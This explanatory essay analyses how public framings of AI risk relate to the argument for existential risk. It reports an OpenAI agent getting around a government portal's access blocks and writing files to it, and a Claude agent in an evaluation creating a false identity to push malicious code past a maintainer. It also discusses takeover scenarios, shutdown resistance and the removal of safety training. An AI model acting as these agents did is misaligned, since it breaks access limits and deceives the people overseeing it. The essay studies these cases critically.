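# How public debate frames AI risk, and how each framing relates to the argument for existential risk

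## What a framing is, and the existential-risk argument it is compared with

A speaker frames an issue by selecting a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy to emphasise, and leaving the rest in the background. Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) uses a handful of framings. Some speakers warn that AI could end humanity. Others present it as a product that has to be safe, a matter for citizens to decide, a tool under human direction, a race between nations, or a threat to jobs, children and neighbourhoods.

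The warning rests on the argument that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future. This argument is decades older than the chatbots that made AI widely discussed. People who use the other framings sometimes rely on parts of it without mentioning it, often don't address it, and occasionally reject it.

### Framing in theory

The sociologist Erving Goffman popularized the idea of frames in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He described them as schemas of interpretation, patterns people already have and use to work out what sort of thing is going on. Someone who sees two men grappling in a park has to decide whether it is a fight, a rehearsal or a wrestling lesson before deciding whether to call the police, and looking more closely may not settle the question.

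Goffman studied how people organise experience. The political communication scholar Robert Entman adapted the idea of framing so that readers could identify frames in a text. In *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), he wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation and a recommended treatment. Not every text does all four. For example, a newspaper story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice may define a problem and imply who is to blame without proposing a remedy.

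Groups fight over frames because each frame tends to favor a particular remedy. Sociologists call these struggles framing contests. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recounts an example from waste management. In the postwar decades, the phrase "resource recovery" covered both recycling and burning rubbish, which hid the advantages of recycling. Supporters of recycling pushed for "resource recovery and recycling" instead, and scholars who studied the case credit the new wording with helping the recycling industry grow.

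Researchers also use "framing" for two kinds of experiment. In equivalence framing, people read the same fact in different words. In the classic test, in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a cautious programme and a gamble to fight an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of respondents chose it. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 would die, only 22% did. In emphasis framing, people read about different aspects of an issue. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed students one of two news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one about free speech and the other about public order. Students who saw the free-speech story were more willing to allow the rally.

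Anyone who reacts differently to "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding one" is being inconsistent, because the two are equivalent. But nearly all the framings in the AI debate are emphasis framings. A person who worries more about AI after reading about job losses than after reading about extinction is not making a mistake, because the two texts contain different information. An experiment that finds one message more persuasive than another therefore cannot easily separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the facts that came with it.

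### The argument in five premises

The argument that advanced AI threatens humanity has no standard version. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues draw on I. J. Good, Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Joseph Carlsmith to reconstruct it as a series of steps, before turning to the objections. Most of the team are academic philosophers; Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The team's reconstruction and Carlsmith's own version together give five premises.

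The capability premise is that developers will build AI systems far more capable than people, perhaps soon. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Writers now use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The premise does not require Good's "intelligence explosion", because slower progress would also lead to superintelligence, though with more warning.

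The next premise, misalignment, is that developers cannot yet reliably give such systems the goals they intend, or check that they have done so. Russell, a computer scientist, illustrates the problem of giving a system the right goals with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and then found that he could not eat. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the problem of checking with a system that has the wrong goals but would pass its tests, because it behaves well for as long as it is weak to avoid being corrected.

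The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects this premise. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing. The usual answer is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could understand that people object to something and still give the objection no weight. Neither side has a proof, but Mitchell's position requires an explanation of why understanding a value would lead a machine to adopt it.

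The power-seeking premise is that systems with many different goals would have reason to gain resources and resist being shut down. Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one worth having only as a means to another. Whatever its final goal, a system is less likely to achieve it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, and more likely to achieve it with more computing power, money or intelligence. As Russell puts it, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The argument does not require malice or a survival instinct, but it does assume that the system plans ahead towards fairly stable goals. The most direct objection is that AI may not work this way.

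The irreversibility premise is that nobody could correct a failure at that level afterwards, so safeguards must work the first time. Swoboda and colleagues derive it from the earlier steps. People would discover that the system was not doing what they meant and would try to stop it or change its goals. The system would have reason to prevent them, and if it were much better than they are at strategy and persuasion, it would probably succeed. A common reply, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people would have many chances to step in long before then. This reply is mainly to the irreversibility premise, and somebody could accept it while granting that alignment is hard.

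The last premise, competition, is that rivalry between companies or states pushes developers to go ahead before they have solved the problem. The chain in Swoboda and colleagues does not include this step, and logically it does not need to. But the premise matters a good deal in practice, because a developer with no rivals could wait if it found that a system could not be trusted.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, put numbers on a similar chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first circulated in 2021. The report gives six probabilities for events by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true:

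- it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan ahead and understand their situation (65%)
- developers have strong incentives to build them (80%)
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%)
- some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%)
- the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%)
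- that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised the total from 5% to more than 10%. These figures are one person's judgement calls, so their exact values deserve little weight. The structure is more useful. Anyone who puts the probability of one premise near zero brings the whole product near zero and so rejects the argument, but failing to mention a premise doesn't change its probability.

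### Misuse, and what "existential" means

AI could also lead to catastrophe without being misaligned, if people misuse it to do mass harm. Swoboda and colleagues, who group misuse with accidents, concentrate on biological and chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and co-authors used an AI system designed to find medicines to look for poisons instead. It generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. Language models might also give people without the training expert knowledge about pathogens, while made-to-order genetic material keeps getting cheaper.

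Misuse and misalignment need different safeguards. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of it pursuing its own goals, but would not prevent misuse, because it would also obey a terrorist.

Writers also disagree about what makes a risk existential. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and irreversible dystopias. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the word for extinction because most of the current discussion concerns extinction. They read Carlsmith's scenario as ending in extinction too, which is doubtful, because his fifth step ends with humanity out of power and his sixth would be unnecessary if that already meant everyone was dead.

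Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of society step by step, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, with no sudden takeover and perhaps no deaths. Only the wider definition counts this as an existential risk. That definition is also better for comparing framings, since several of them concern who stays in charge.

### Two maps of the debate

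Fabrizio Gilardi and co-authors, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, examined the volume and tone of news about AI and proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the belief that faster technological progress is itself the right course), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The scheme is useful for sorting opinion pieces by what their writers fear or hope for, but less useful for sorting them by the remedies they propose. Two writers who both worry about present-day harm fall under the same narrative even if one wants a regulator and the other wants companies to hire better engineers.

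Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They then used a method that places words in a mathematical space according to how people use them and picks out clusters. One cluster from Twitter, which they labelled "Existential Risk", had "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out" as its nearest words. Other clusters concerned bias, job replacement, killer robots and vacuum cleaners. The team treat these clusters as building blocks that speakers combine. For example, an entrepreneur might combine computer chips with talk of a new industrial revolution, while a critic might combine them with fear.

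They also held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people interviewed both times. They identified three debates in the two kinds of material.

The debate over method is about whether to build AI from the top down, with rules that experts write, or from the bottom up, by letting a system learn from enormous quantities of data. Supporters of the bottom-up approach talked about abilities that emerge as systems grow. Several interviewees complained that nobody could properly evaluate the results. This complaint is close to the misalignment premise, but they were mostly thinking of unreliable predictions.

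Views in the debate over mind range from AI as a tool to AI as something like a coworker, and they bear directly on the power-seeking premise. If AI is a tool, talk of its resisting shutdown makes little sense. One interviewee who rejected the humanlike picture, a researcher at a leading laboratory given the pseudonym Ryan, accepted that systems might become superintelligent but thought they would probably lack "any overarching goal". Ryan therefore accepted the capability premise but rejected the one on which power-seeking rests. Another interviewee, Raymond, objected to the tool picture because a mere tool cannot refuse a malicious user, and Raymond wanted a system that could. That objection concerns the misuse path.

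The moral debate is about whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, seldom both.

The interviewees had the most trouble with Entman's second function, identifying the cause. When asked who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often named the data, followed by developers and the governments that use the technology. One described an international ethics committee that broke up because its members could not agree on standards for something that was not a moral agent.

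The study has clear limits, since its interviewees were recruited through LinkedIn events, half of them lived in the United States, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Anthis and colleagues also do not claim that frames cause any particular outcome. Still, their three debates show where speakers disagree with the existential-risk argument better than a list of fears would, because each debate is close to a premise of the argument or to a remedy.

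### Comparing a framing with the argument

To compare a framing with the argument, we can ask which of the five premises a speaker who uses it relies on, leaves out or denies. We can also ask whether the framing's remedy would reduce the risk if the argument were right.

In a short news item, leaving out the argument for existential risk looks like denying it, but the two commit a speaker to different things. A campaigner for safer chatbots who never mentions superintelligence could later accept the whole argument without retracting anything, while a commentator who insists that software only ever does what people tell it to do would have to retract that claim.

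People can ask whether a proposed remedy would reduce existential risk without believing the argument for that risk, and the speaker's motives do not settle the answer. A law that made companies submit their models to outside testers, even if passed purely to protect consumers, would also give those testers a chance to notice a misaligned system. Conversely, a warning that rests on every premise of the argument can help to produce the race its author feared. Anthis and colleagues point out that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" may reach investors as "Superintelligence is coming". They mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down to prevent existential catastrophe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to found the company, though this is a single anecdote.

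### One breach, five tellings

On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Canberra), researchers at OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it carried out the task over many steps without a person directing each one. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age* based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health scheme.

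According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found a way around this, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI said the agent had discovered how to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

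OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September they emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

Those facts support at least five stories.

In the loss-of-control framing, the problem is a machine that went past a barrier in pursuit of an innocent goal, and the cause is that nobody knows how to train such systems to stop. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, came close to this framing when he said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and that "humans must remain in control". In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects AI systems to keep behaving in ways "difficult to predict, monitor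 and control". The remedy that best fits this framing is to hold back more capable systems until someone can show that they stay within bounds.

The breach gives the existential-risk argument some support, but not much. An agent that gains access it was not given because that access helps with its task is an example of instrumental convergence on a very small scale. But OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had set up lasting access, there is no report that it resisted shutdown, and staff at Services Australia were able to fix the vulnerability. The delay in checking the agent's actions is stronger evidence, since the company that ran it took weeks to find out what it had done.

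If the story is told as a product failure, the company is at fault instead, because it let a defective system loose and was slow to admit it, and the remedy is law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what the government announced on 10 November: an AI safety regulator, independent checks of models, rapid notification of incidents and "significant penalties" for companies that fall short. The review had also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". However, OpenAI had never sold this model, so rules that apply only once a product reaches customers would not have covered it.

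No official seems to have explicitly framed the breach as a lack of public consent, though some public statements and coverage could support that framing. On this view, the wrong is that a private company chose to train and test agents on the open internet without asking the public, whose records and services the agents could reach. Albanese said that people "have a right to know". In The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a summary that the newspaper labels AI-generated connects the breach with "social licence" and with disputes over data-centre approvals. The remedy is to give the public a say before the next experiment. Albanese referred the incident to a parliamentary inquiry, which gives the public a limited say, but only after the fact.

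OpenAI's own account emphasises a human design choice. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for what the company's models did "during internal training and evaluation". The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of the public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese presents the agent as the actor, refusing to take no for an answer. In OpenAI's account, the important act came earlier, when people let a model without the usual safeguards reach live government websites. The company takes the blame but also keeps control of the repair. In October 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

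Finally, the breach can also be framed as a national security matter. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a foreign state was behind it. In this framing, it hardly matters why the agent got in. The cause is a weak government system in a world where attacks are getting easier, and the remedy is defence. PM&C's review recommends retiring old technology, taking systems off the internet where possible and using AI more to protect networks.

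Set against the five premises, the tellings compare as follows.

| Telling | Premises it relies on | Premises it leaves out | Premises it denies | Would the remedy help if the argument were right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Misalignment; power-seeking in a mild form; capability, when the speaker looks ahead | Competition, and usually irreversibility | None | Yes, if rival developers had to hold back too |
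| Product failure | Misalignment, as a defect | Capability, power-seeking | None outright, but penalties after the harm assume that someone is still able to impose them | Partly: outside checks and fast reporting would, fines after an irreversible failure would not |
| Lack of consent | None, or competition as the reason companies did not ask | The technical premises | None | Only if the public, once asked, chose caution |
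| Human design choice | None | Capability, irreversibility, competition | Power-seeking, if the speaker holds that human decisions explain everything | Somewhat, as long as commercial pressure did not wear the voluntary measures away |
| National security | Capability, as a growing threat from outside | Misalignment, irreversibility | None | Unclear: stronger defences would slow criminals and some rogue systems, while a push for better AI could speed up the race |

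The Australian government did not choose among these but accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including closer exchanges with AI companies, mandatory reporting and changes to the criminal law. The review states the competition premise when it mentions "market incentives to develop increasingly capable AI systems quickly", and argues from this that incentives for safety should be equally strong.

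## Warnings of extinction: how a technical argument became a public message

A speaker who presents the Medicare breach as a story about losing control uses a small part of a much longer argument. Nick Bostrom gave that argument its best-known form in a dense book in 2014. Over the next twelve years, other people turned it into an open letter, a single sentence, a book title and a social media post. These shorter versions included fewer of the argument's five premises, and their writers relied instead on the signatories' standing, personal probability estimates and comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics.

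### From a book to an open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers all five premises, including competition. It opens with a short version of the argument, a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame owls first, but the others fly off to look for an egg because they think finding one will be hard enough. The fable teaches readers nothing about computers, but it includes the misalignment premise, which most later short versions drop.

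In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", without including the book's argument.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The letter keeps three premises of the argument for existential risk. On capability, it asks whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". On misalignment, it describes systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". On competition, it describes an "out-of-control race".

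The letter's main text leaves out power-seeking. It says that nobody can reliably control these systems, but not why a system would resist control. That part of the argument appears only in a footnote citing Bostrom and Carlsmith. The letter addresses irreversibility only by asking whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization", and the word "extinction" does not appear. It also draws on several other framings by asking about propaganda, lost jobs and decisions left to "unelected tech leaders".

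The letter proposed that laboratories use the pause to write shared safety protocols, that outside experts audit those protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a six-month pause for research. It is weaker against the letter's other demand, that developers show that a powerful system is safe before they build it, because such a rule takes years to set up.

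### Twenty-two words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter message, a single sentence that called on the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as "pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) pointed out, however, that executives of the major AI companies had not signed the March letter.

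The sentence names an outcome and ranks its priority. It gives no mechanism, states none of the five premises, and proposes no action that would have required a sacrifice from signatories. The omissions were deliberate. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that when Hendrycks listed pathways to catastrophe for a journalist, he included people using AI to make biological weapons, which is the misuse path. Somebody who thought the power-seeking premise was nonsense but worried about engineered diseases could have signed in good conscience. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many informed people were worried, but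 not that they accepted the argument about misaligned machines.

The public message relied on the signatories' authority, where the technical argument had relied on its premises. The center's press release presents the coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI is one of the world's most important problems, and lists the signatories' textbooks, prizes and citation counts. Signatures cannot establish that, but they can give readers who are unable to judge the technical case a reason to take it seriously. Some signatures are a stronger reason than others. Bengio's is stronger than those of the inventor of internet telephony and a former president of Estonia, who also signed, because he knows more about how neural networks learn.

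Readers learn more from the comparisons than from the signatories' authority. Nuclear war and pandemics are catastrophes that cross borders, and governments already spend money to prevent them, so a reader can quickly grasp the scale of the danger and guess at a remedy. Hendrycks proposed such a remedy in the press release, saying that countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. The nuclear comparison also brings competition back into the argument, because most readers know about the arms race.

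But comparing AI to nuclear weapons and viruses does not convey misalignment or power-seeking, which are what make AI different from other dangerous technologies. A warhead does not try to avoid being dismantled, and a virus does not behave well during an inspection so that the inspectors will leave. Readers who rely on these comparisons will probably picture AI as something terrible that a person sets off. The press release's headline also stretched the comparison by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", when the signatories had agreed only that it deserved a place among the same priorities.

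### The discussion on LessWrong

While the public message came to state only the outcome, the people who had developed the argument were paying more attention to misuse. The evidence comes from a study of 884 posts on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and where much of the thinking about AI alignment took place. The posts were tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" and dated from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

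The researchers began by reading a small sample closely and found two framings. In what they called abstract AI risk, the danger comes from the AI itself, and writers argue philosophically. One post held that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out. In tangible AI risk, the danger comes from people misusing existing systems, and writers point to demonstrations. In another post, the writers reported removing the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, for less than $200.

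To measure the two framings across all the posts, the team wrote 32 sample sentences for each framing and used a small language model to score how close each post was in meaning to each set. On 40 posts that the team had also sorted by hand, the method matched their agreed answer 85% of the time, slightly more often than the individual coders agreed with one another (80%).

Tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. The researchers think this simple count exaggerates the change. After removing posts that their method could not classify confidently, they still found a shift of about 0.41 standard deviations. They also found a smaller shift of 0.29 standard deviations around the release of GPT-4, but it was no longer statistically significant under a stricter filter. They found no sign of two camps, because most authors wrote both kinds of post.

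A flaw in the measure could explain part of the result, because one of the sample sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name. Posts written after ChatGPT's release were far more likely to contain that name, and so to score as tangible, whatever their writers were worried about. The direction of the change is still plausible, and abstract posts remained the majority throughout.

### A book title as an argument

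Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to explain the mechanism to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them. They compare this to human evolution, in which people evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide none. To readers who ask exactly how a superintelligence would win, they reply that a beginner playing a strong chess program can safely predict losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

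Most people saw only the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because the title is a conditional, it keeps a trace of the capability premise. The word "anyone" also adds a point about competition that the 2023 statement lacked, that it does not matter whether a careful or a careless company builds it first. The title leaves out the book's reasons and an important qualification, that the prediction applies to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

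The book's analogies drew some of the sharpest objections. A reader commenting on a review in The Argument complained that Yudkowsky likes to talk about horses, whose numbers people do control, when plenty of less intelligent organisms, such as the mosquito that spreads malaria, are not under human control. The example shows that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but it is less reassuring than it looks because mosquitoes survive by breeding fast and living almost anywhere. Large animals that breed slowly and need a particular habitat have done much worse.

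The book's remedy is an international ban, with governments monitoring the chips needed to train AI. If the argument is right, a ban that held would address the problem more directly than a pause by one company or one country. Two commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a ban would hold. One predicted that the United States and China would both cheat and build hidden data centres. The other replied that it would be hard to hide them from each other's secret services, even before any inspectors arrived, and quoted Yudkowsky's proposal that governments treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". The 2023 signatories had put the two risks side by side. Someone who fully accepts the irreversibility premise has a reason to rank preventing extinction by AI higher, since some people would survive a nuclear war, but few governments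 would follow the reasoning that far.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. In the first of his seven posts, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

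The first post includes only the capability and competition parts of the argument. Another post predicts systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). This is a claim about capability, though it sounds like the power-seeking premise. Coxon says what the systems will be able to do but not why they would want to do it. The starkest claim in the thread is that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

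Some accounts made Coxon's allegations broader than they were. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months, compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was concerned about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

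Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon had not said what anybody should do. That is true of the first post but not of the whole thread. The sixth post was much less likely to spread than the first, but according to paddo it says that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". His comment about the lack of a plan got less attention than the probability, but it supplied the premise that Coxon's first post had left out.

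Coxon had made a claim about what people in the industry believe. Hubinger confirmed that it was true of him, and two Anthropic colleagues called Coxon's account broadly accurate. People in the industry can confirm that they hold this belief, but they can't confirm in the same way that it is true.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's exit with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Paddo attributes Coxon's far greater reach to the replies from colleagues. Lichtenberg points to existing public anger about data centres and to what the economist Timur Kuran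 and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

### Christiano's lectures

Two months later, in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a warning in lectures over three evenings in Toronto, which the press then shortened. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

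That definition includes power-seeking and irreversibility, and other parts of the lectures supplied the rest of the argument. On misalignment, Christiano and Hinton argued that training rewards a system for getting a high score, not for helping anyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's example from a UK AI Security Institute safety evaluation, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a false identity to vouch for the code. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's explanation of why a shutdown might fail. A system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, until ordinary people could not tell whether the AI or the government was to blame. The Claude episode involved one agent in one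 test and was far from a takeover, but it is an observed case of an AI deceiving a person to finish a job, which Bostrom could only imagine in 2014.

Some of this was lost again in print. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano at length and accurately, but under the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano said that a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" if one happened. Neither statement implies that most people will probably die. He did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely of many causes can still be unlikely.

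A podcast the following week was reported in the same way. Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", a statement about orders of magnitude. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented it as an estimate.

### What a personal probability means

By 2026 these numbers had become the most portable part of the message. They look comparable and are not.

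| Speaker | What would happen | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Hinton | A catastrophe that AI causes | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, with or without extinction | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Within three years | About 50% |

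Christiano's two figures show how much the conditions matter. If the chance of a takeover were 10% in the first year and 50% over three, the risk in the second and third years together would have to be

1 − 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

Two of Christiano's statements help explain the jump from 10% to 44%. He said that much of the risk lay further in the future. He also said that the first-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, so the two figures describe different scenarios.

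These numbers are personal degrees of confidence, not frequencies, because nobody has observed many civilisations building superintelligence. We normally judge people who state such probabilities by whether the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. But nobody's record can include human extinction, only the fact that it has not happened yet. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance in the next decade and another gives it no chance. If humanity is still here at the end of the decade, that outcome favours the second person's estimate by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, which is hardly any evidence.

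Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about a new danger, though sceptics sometimes cite it. Any species able to calculate its own historical extinction rate would get zero, including one about to die out.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls estimates of annihilation useless. He considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, though he thinks disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating, and he complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He also doubts the insiders' independence, because they work in companies with what he calls a "religious energy". If he is right, the worries of a hundred employees at one laboratory are much weaker evidence than they would be if each person had reached them independently. Lambert concedes that many of the same people have repeatedly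 been right about how fast AI would improve. That is a reason to trust them on capability, but less of a reason to trust them on whether a very capable system would seize power, where they have no track record.

Lambert's own near-zero estimate is also a personal probability, and nobody can score its accuracy either. Such estimates can still inform a decision. A regulator choosing whether to require outside testing does not need to know whether the risk is 3% or 15%, since both are far above what people accept from aircraft or power stations. But to choose between a ban and a slowdown, the regulator would need to know how much each would reduce the risk, and warnings of extinction rarely include those figures.

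### Candour and marketing

A company that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The company may be admitting something that most companies would hide, or it may be advertising to investors. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, took the second view in March 2023, before the extinction statement appeared. For someone in Sam Altman's position, Merchant wrote, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". Others have since argued that such warnings also serve the industry politically.

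Coxon tried to answer this in the thread. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he said that executives tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, they are doing the opposite of what an advertiser would do, but the public has only his word for the private conversations. His resignation is better evidence, because he gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so the sacrifice was incomplete, although he accused OpenAI too.

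Hubinger gave up nothing comparable and kept his job, but an admission that the company has no plan for controlling its most important future product would be strange advertising. Some readers believed him completely and were still unhappy. The writer Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a speaker is sincere, readers will naturally ask why they are still building the technology.

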